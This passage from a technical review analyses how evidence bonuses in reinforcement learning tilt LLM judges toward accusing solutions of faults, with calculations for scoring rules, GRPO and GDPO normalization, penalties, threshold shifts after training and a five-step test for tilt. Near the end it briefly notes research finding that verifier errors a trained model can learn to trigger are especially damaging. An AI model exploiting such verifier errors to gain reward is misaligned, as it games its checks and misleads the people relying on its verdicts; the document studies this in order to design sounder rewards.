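Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a judge to rate each of two solutions from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right), using a logarithmic score as the reward. Before training, the judge gave almost every solution a high rating, so it was overconfident that solutions were right. Training separated the ratings of right and wrong solutions and made the judge much better at noticing when both were wrong.

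The reward isn't quite proper, because Garg and colleagues compress ratings into the range from 0.1 to 0.9 before scoring them. As a result, the best rating is 7.5 for a solution with a 70% chance of being right and 10 for one with a 90% chance. They preferred the logarithmic score because, they say, squared error often pushes predictions to the extremes. Squared error is proper, so in theory it shouldn't do this, but the division that Bereket and Leskovec studied would have that effect.

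Another obstacle is that the model may hardly vary its stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidences stay bunched together during training, even under calibration rewards. If every answer in a group gives the same verdict and states 0.9, they all earn the same Brier score and the model learns nothing from the group. To fix this, the paper first uses supervised training to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values.

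### What an evidence bonus does to honest confidence

The two lines of research can be combined to predict what a judge should do when its reward includes both an evidence bonus and a Brier term. The calculations below are new, and no published experiment seems to have tested them.

Suppose the bonus w doesn't depend on stated confidence. An honest judge that accuses an item with probability q of being faulty earns q² from the verdict and Brier terms, plus wsq from the bonus. Clearing the item earns (1 − q)². Accusing is better when

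$$q > \frac{1}{2 + ws}$$

This threshold is the same as without the Brier term. If the judge reports its confidence honestly, its expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q) under either verdict, so the penalty doesn't affect which verdict it chooses. The judge therefore accuses too readily but still reports its confidence honestly. With w = 1 and s = 0.6, it accuses an item that has a 40% chance of being faulty and states a confidence of 40%.

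Such a judge would pass any calibration test while making many false accusations. But readers could spot the weak accusations by their stated confidence, since an accusation made with less than 50% confidence means the judge thinks the item is probably sound.

Now suppose the bonus grows with confidence, so that valid evidence earns wγ. This might seem a sensible way to reward conviction backed by proof. The judge now gains by overstating its confidence, and its best statement is

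$$\gamma = q\left(1 + \frac{ws}{2}\right)$$

up to a maximum of 100%. The next table compares the two bonuses, again with w = 1 and s = 0.6.

| Chance the item is faulty | Fixed bonus | Bonus that grows with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Clear, stating 65% | Clear, stating 65% |
| 40% | Accuse, stating 40% | Clear, stating 60% |
| 45% | Accuse, stating 45% | Accuse, stating 59% |
| 60% | Accuse, stating 60% | Accuse, stating 78% |
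| 80% | Accuse, stating 80% | Accuse, stating 100% |

The growing bonus shifts the threshold less, to 0.435 instead of 0.385, but it makes the judge overconfident in every accusation while leaving its confidence in clearances calibrated. Pooled calibration error would understate this overconfidence because it averages accusations with clearances.

With a strict evidence gate, the confidence a judge states when it accuses depends on what the Brier term counts as success. If it counts any correct verdict, the judge states q, the chance that the item is faulty. If it counts only accusations that earn the reward, the judge states qs, the chance that the item is faulty and the evidence passes. At q = 0.9 and s = 0.6, qs is 54%, which looks underconfident to anyone who reads it as the chance of a fault. The threshold for accusing is 1/(1 + s) in both cases.

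### Asymmetric rules that keep confidence honest

A designer who wants to penalize a confident false accusation more heavily than a confident missed fault can still reward honest confidence. A proof by He and colleagues helps explain why. Damani and colleagues' reward equals twice the average result over a set of bets, one for every target t from 0 to 1. The model takes a bet if its stated confidence is at least t, gaining 1 − t if it is right and losing t if it is wrong. Misstating its confidence therefore lowers its expected reward, because overstating it leads the model to take unfavorable bets and understating it leads the model to skip favorable ones.

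Those bets all count equally, but they don't have to. The general formula in Damani and colleagues' proof allows any non-negative weight for each level of probability. For a judge that states the probability x that an item is faulty, making the weight proportional to that level gives these penalties:

| Stated probability of a fault | Brier: item is sound | Brier: item is faulty | Asymmetric: item is sound | Asymmetric: item is faulty |
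|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | x² | (1 − x)² | 2x³ | 1 − 3x² + 2x³ |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.002 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under the asymmetric rule, the penalty is 2 for a completely confident false accusation and 1 for a completely confident missed fault. A judge still minimizes its average penalty by reporting the true probability of a fault, q. The average penalty changes with the reported probability x at the rate 6x(x − q), so it falls until x reaches q and rises after that.

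The judge must state the probability of a fault whichever verdict it gives, so that the penalty doesn't affect which verdict it chooses. Doubling the Brier penalty for accusations would also keep stated confidence honest, but it would penalize doubtful accusations more than doubtful clearances. With the usual verdict reward, that would raise the threshold for accusing from 0.5 to about 0.62.

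## Which corrections remove the tilt, and what do they cost?

A judge trained with an evidence bonus may accuse too readily even when it reports its confidence honestly. A designer can offset this tilt by changing the reward, by changing how the optimizer combines rewards, or by making a correction after training. Numbers below without a named source are new calculations from the threshold rule and GRPO's formulas.

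### A penalty for false accusations

With an evidence bonus, accusing a faulty item earns 1 + ws more than clearing it, while clearing a sound item earns only 1 more than accusing it. A penalty of k for each false accusation widens the gap on sound items to 1 + k. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{1+k}{2+ws+k}$$

which equals 1/2 when k = ws. With w = 1 and s = 0.6, the right penalty is 0.6. Both gaps are then 1.6, and the threshold rises from 0.385 to 0.5.

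The right penalty changes during training, because s does. If s reaches 0.8, the penalty has to rise to 0.8 as well.

| Evidence success rate s | No penalty | Penalty fixed at 0.6 | Penalty that tracks ws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

A fixed penalty makes the judge too reluctant to accuse early in training and too willing later. During ARBITER's training, the share of its attempted counterexamples that worked rose from 65% to 86%. Under a fixed penalty of 0.65, that rise would lower the threshold for accusing from 0.50 to 0.47.

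A designer can recalculate k every few steps by taking recent accusations against faulty items and finding the share whose evidence passed. It is better to measure that share on items where the judge's sampled verdicts disagree, because evidence is usually harder to find for doubtful items.

The penalty does nothing in the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so cancels the size of any two-level reward. The designer has to drop that division, and the evidence on whether doing so harms training is mixed. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and found that a version without the division did at least as well as the standard one. But Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model never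 learned the format without the division, whereas it got the format right 76% of the time when trained with the original GRPO.

A strict evidence gate needs the opposite correction, a penalty of 1 − s for missed faults. At s = 0.6 the penalty is 0.4, and it should shrink as the evidence improves.

### A matched bonus for clearing

A designer can instead reward evidence for both verdicts. One of Yuan and colleagues' test claims is that a company was founded in 2004 and has its headquarters in San Francisco. A fact-checker that accepts the claim could earn a bonus for citing the sentence that supports it. If this bonus is w′ and the citation passes the check with probability s′, the threshold is

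$$\frac{1+w's'}{2+ws+w's'}$$

The two bonuses balance when w′s′ = ws, so equal bonuses don't balance if one kind of evidence is easier to produce. With w = w′ = 1, s = 0.6 and s′ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.55, and the judge leans toward clearing. Reducing the citation bonus w′ to 0.63 makes the reward neutral.

The balance also depends on the item's length. If a summary makes ten claims and each citation passes 95% of the time, all ten pass only 60% of the time. Judging one claim at a time avoids this problem.

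The check must also test the citation's content. If it tested only format and length, like the one Yuan and colleagues used, the judge would earn a clearance bonus almost automatically, and at w′ = 1 the bonus would raise the threshold to 0.56.

In some tasks, such as judging code, there is no proof of soundness that training could reward. Where a check can only expose faults, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats an answer that passes as not yet falsified. A code judge could earn a bonus for tests that a sound program passes, but trivial tests would earn it most easily. Scoring the tests by how many deliberately broken versions of the program they catch would help, but it would require many more test runs.

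Even without evidence of soundness, the designer can add a constant bonus ws to the reward for every correct clearance. In GRPO, this has exactly the same effect as the penalty k = ws, because both make the reward gap between the two verdicts on a sound item 1 + ws, and GRPO's advantages depend only on such gaps.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which changes how GRPO combines several rewards. GRPO adds up an answer's rewards and then compares the total with the group's. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, by subtracting the group's average for that reward and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding them. It then rescales the whole batch, which doesn't affect the balance between accusing and clearing.

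They show the difference with two answers, each scored with two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, while GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41.

Suppose a judge gives eight answers about a faulty item. Four are accusations, two of them with valid evidence, and four are clearances. The verdict reward is 1 for each accusation and 0 for each clearance, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it contributes +1 to accusations and −1 to clearances. The evidence reward is 1 for two answers and 0 for six, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so it contributes +1.73 to the answers with valid evidence and −0.58 to the rest.

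On a sound item, four accusations receive no reward and four clearances receive the verdict reward. The table compares the advantages on the faulty item under GDPO and three other methods. The "centered" column shows a variant explained below.

| | GRPO without division | GRPO with division | GDPO | Evidence centered among accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse, valid evidence (2 answers) | +1.25 | +1.51 | +2.73 | +1.00 |
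| Accuse, failed evidence (2 answers) | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.42 | 0 |
| Clear (4 answers) | −0.75 | −0.90 | −1.58 | −0.50 |
| Total push toward accusing | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Push toward clearing on a sound item | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Threshold | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

GDPO doesn't remove the tilt. It restores the bonus's effect on the verdict, which the original GRPO happens to cancel. The effect is slightly larger than in GRPO without division, because normalization gives extra weight to rare successes. A smaller weight on the evidence reward reduces the tilt. At a weight of 0.2, the threshold is 0.47.

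Liu and colleagues found GDPO useful for its intended purpose. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy on tool calls with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. They also tested GDPO on mathematics and coding, but not on judging.

A different normalization would remove the tilt in this example without requiring the designer to know s. It compares the evidence in each accusation only with the evidence in the group's other accusations. Two accusations then gain 0.5 for their evidence and two lose 0.5. These amounts cancel, so the bonus trains the judge to find better evidence without training it to accuse more.

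*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) normalizes right and wrong answers separately. This correction applies that step only to the judge's evidence bonus, which keeps the verdict signal. Applying it to the whole reward would erase that signal, because all the right answers to an item share a verdict.

The cancellation is exact only if the judge states its verdict before anything else. When the judge reasons first, reinforcing the reasoning that led to good evidence could still make accusations more common. A group with only one accusation also provides no training signal for evidence. No published experiment seems to have tested this correction on a judge.

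### Normalizing each class separately

Yuan and colleagues call "label-conditional reward normalization" the natural fix for their fact-checker's tilt, but they leave it to future work and give no formula. If, as the name suggests, it means rescaling the rewards separately for supported and unsupported claims, it would have no effect in their training setup. All eight answers in a group are about the same claim, so all eight would be rescaled alike, and GRPO's own normalization would cancel the change.

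The rescaling has to come after that step and act on the advantages, as CAPO's factor of 0.5 does for hallucination detection. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the neutral choice is to divide each class's advantages by that class's payoff gap, which is A for faulty items and B for sound ones. In the example group, A is 1.5, so the division reduces the push toward accusing from 3.0 to 2.0, which matches the sound item's push toward clearing. Like the penalty, the factor has to change with s.

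Dividing by a standard deviation does not reliably remove the tilt, even when the reward depends only on the verdict. *CoVerRL* (2026) shows that each class's push on the judge is then proportional to the standard deviation of that class's rewards. If a judge is right on 50% of faulty items and 90% of sound ones, the push from the faulty items is 1.67 times as large.

### Separate stages and separate models

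Training the verdict and the evidence in separate stages helps only if the later stage doesn't undo the earlier one. Critique-RL's critics kept their accuracy best when the second stage still included a reward for the verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov solved a different problem by starting with a large reward for proof and then reducing it, which keeps a judge from ceasing to make accusations.

A designer could also end training with a stage that rewards only the verdict, on equal numbers of faulty and sound items. Dong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this could reduce the tilt. They fine-tuned four models on labeled questions about whether to use a tool. All four had been too reluctant to use one, and training brought them close to neutral and raised accuracy on new questions by 17 to 24 points. But the gain in skill didn't carry over to other benchmarks. A verdict-only stage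 may also weaken the judge's search for evidence, as a verdict-only reward did in ARBITER's trial run.

Using two models separates the evidence reward from the verdict more cleanly. The first, a searcher, looks for a fault in every item and earns a reward for valid evidence, but gives no verdict. The second, a judge, reads the item and the search results, gives the verdict, and earns 1 if it is right. The judge's threshold for calling an item faulty is 1/2 whatever the size of the evidence reward, and better searches still improve its verdicts. The searcher can train on faulty items alone without learning to call everything faulty, because it gives no verdicts. This approach requires a second model and a full search of every sound item. The judge must also learn how often the searcher's claims are wrong, which Shao and colleagues used a meta-verifier to assess.

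### Moving the threshold after training

A designer can keep the training as it is and change how much suspicion is needed for an accusation. This requires a score that ranks items by suspicion and some labeled items for choosing the cutoff. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes such a score as one verdict's share of the total probability of the possible verdict words. The verdict alone has only two possible values, so it discards most of the ranking.

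The cutoff may need little data. Dong and colleagues added a constant to the score of one answer word, using fifty labeled examples per benchmark to choose the constant. Balanced accuracy stayed level or improved in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. When they instead altered internal activations to push every model toward acting, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of 25 combinations. Designers therefore have to set the direction of the correction for the task on which they will use the judge.

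The cutoff is also specific to one prompt. In *Represented but misread*, adding a sentence about the base rate to the prompt moved c by 0.42 on average.

Reinforcement learning can leave the score almost unusable. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and trains with the example bonus (w = 1, s = 0.6) to the optimum under the KL penalty. Its log-odds of accusing are then (2.6q − 1)/β, ignoring differences between accusations. Moving its threshold back to q = 0.5 requires subtracting 0.3/β from the log-odds, which is 3 at β = 0.1 and 30 at β = 0.01. At the smaller β, the judge would clear an item with q = 0.45 only about once in 24 million answers.

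In theory the log-odds still rank the items correctly, but the designer must be able to read them. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that, in a Gemma model used as a verifier, the losing verdict typically had a probability of one in ten billion. It concludes that such scores "cannot support a tuned threshold", although log-odds separate close cases better than probabilities do. When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, even the log-odds may reveal little, because the verdict word only copies the reasoning's conclusion, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also finds.

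The alternative is to sample several answers and set a cutoff on the number of accusations. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested this on mathematical proofs, allowing at most 5% false accusations. On a set of Putnam problems, one model caught 41.4% of the faulty solutions with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64, so most of the benefit came within the first 16 votes. Voting can't help when a judge gives the same answer every time. In the β = 0.01 example, items with q = 0.45 and q = 0.95 both get 16 accusations out of 16, so no cutoff can separate them.

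Moving the cutoff can also turn a clearance into an accusation for which the judge has not yet written any evidence.

### When a tilt is useful

A designer may want a judge that leans one way because the two errors have different consequences. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the judge picks one that it considers sound. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that clearing faulty answers limits this method permanently. Let p be the share of answers that are sound and M the share of faulty answers that the judge clears. If the judge never rejects a sound answer, the chance that the chosen answer is sound approaches

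$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)M}$$

as N grows. With p = 0.3 and M = 0.2, this is 68%, however many answers the model writes. The reason is simple. The judge chooses among the answers it has cleared, and generating more of them doesn't change the proportion that are faulty.

If the judge makes only the opposite error, rejecting sound answers but never clearing faulty ones, its chance of finding a sound answer approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. If such a judge rejects half of the sound answers, it has a 73% chance of finding one among eight answers and a 99% chance among 32. Zhang notes that work from 2024 had already found a similar ceiling for programs resampled until they pass weak tests.

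Most judges make both errors, and false accusations also lower the ceiling. With p = 0.3 and M = 0.2, rejecting half of the sound answers lowers it from 68% to 52%. A lean toward accusing still raises the ceiling if it removes enough faulty answers. Judges A and B from the earlier example have the same d′, but A accuses 70% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, while B accuses 90% and 30%. At p = 0.3, A's ceiling is 56% and B's is 75%. However, B requires more sampling, since it needs ten answers to have a 95% chance of clearing at least one, while A needs five.

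Agrawal and colleagues apply their argument to models that score each step of a solution. Their training method, PRISM, teaches such a model to rank a right step above a wrong one. PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the model passed from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Those rates give a d′ of 1.21 before and after training, while c falls from +1.11 to +0.53. At this cutoff, PRISM seems to have changed only the model's readiness to reject. However, Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off across other cutoffs, which would mean the model also gained some skill.

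The model was more useful afterwards as a source of rewards for training. When it supplied the reward for training a small model on mathematics, the small model's accuracy on one set of school problems rose from 31% to 43%, though its scores fell slightly on two of the other five benchmarks.

A tilt toward accusing is harder to justify when the judge's verdicts serve as a training reward. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) compared the effects of rejecting correct programs and accepting wrong ones. When the verifier only filtered training data, discarding three quarters of the correct programs did no measurable harm, but letting in a much smaller amount of wrong programs lowered performance by 1.58 points. When the verifier supplied the reward, wrong rejections did hurt, because they trained the model away from programs that worked. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise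 could not establish that accepting bad answers is inherently worse for training than rejecting good ones.

Random errors also seem to harm training less than they harm selection. When Hou flipped 10% of a verifier's verdicts at random, choosing the best of 32 answers kept only 57% of the possible gain, while two training runs kept 91% and 106%. Egashira and colleagues found that errors the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a review of such experiments.

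For a reviewer whose comments go to people, such as OpenAI's code reviewer, the lean may need to go the other way. Whatever the purpose, the designer can choose the threshold t and set the penalty for false accusations to

$$k=\frac{t(2+ws)-1}{1-t}$$

With ws = 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 needs a penalty of 1.4. If the formula gives a negative number, the reward needs a penalty for missed faults instead.

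### A test for tilt

A developer can test a reward term for tilt in five steps:

1. Train matched runs with and without the term, from the same starting model and with the same data, prompt and number of steps. Use several seeds. In a third set of runs, pay the bonus for right accusations at random, at the starting rate s, as in the control that Bottman and Oblomkov used.
2. Test every run on the same faulty and sound items, and include doubtful ones. Repeat the test during training, since an early shift may reverse.
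3. Report the hit rate and the false-accusation rate, then calculate d′ and c. If a rate is 0% or 100%, add 0.5 to the number of accusations and 1 to the number of items in both classes, a standard correction that *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses. If suspicion varies more among faulty items than among sound ones, d′ can mislead, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* gives an alternative called d_a.
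4. Compare average confidence with the share of right verdicts, separately for accusations and clearances.
5. Measure how often evidence passes on faulty items and on sound ones, and have someone read a sample of the reasons.

For a judge with a d′ of 2, the example bonus should lower c by about 0.23. To detect that shift four times out of five, the test set needs roughly 330 items of each class, before allowing for differences between training runs.
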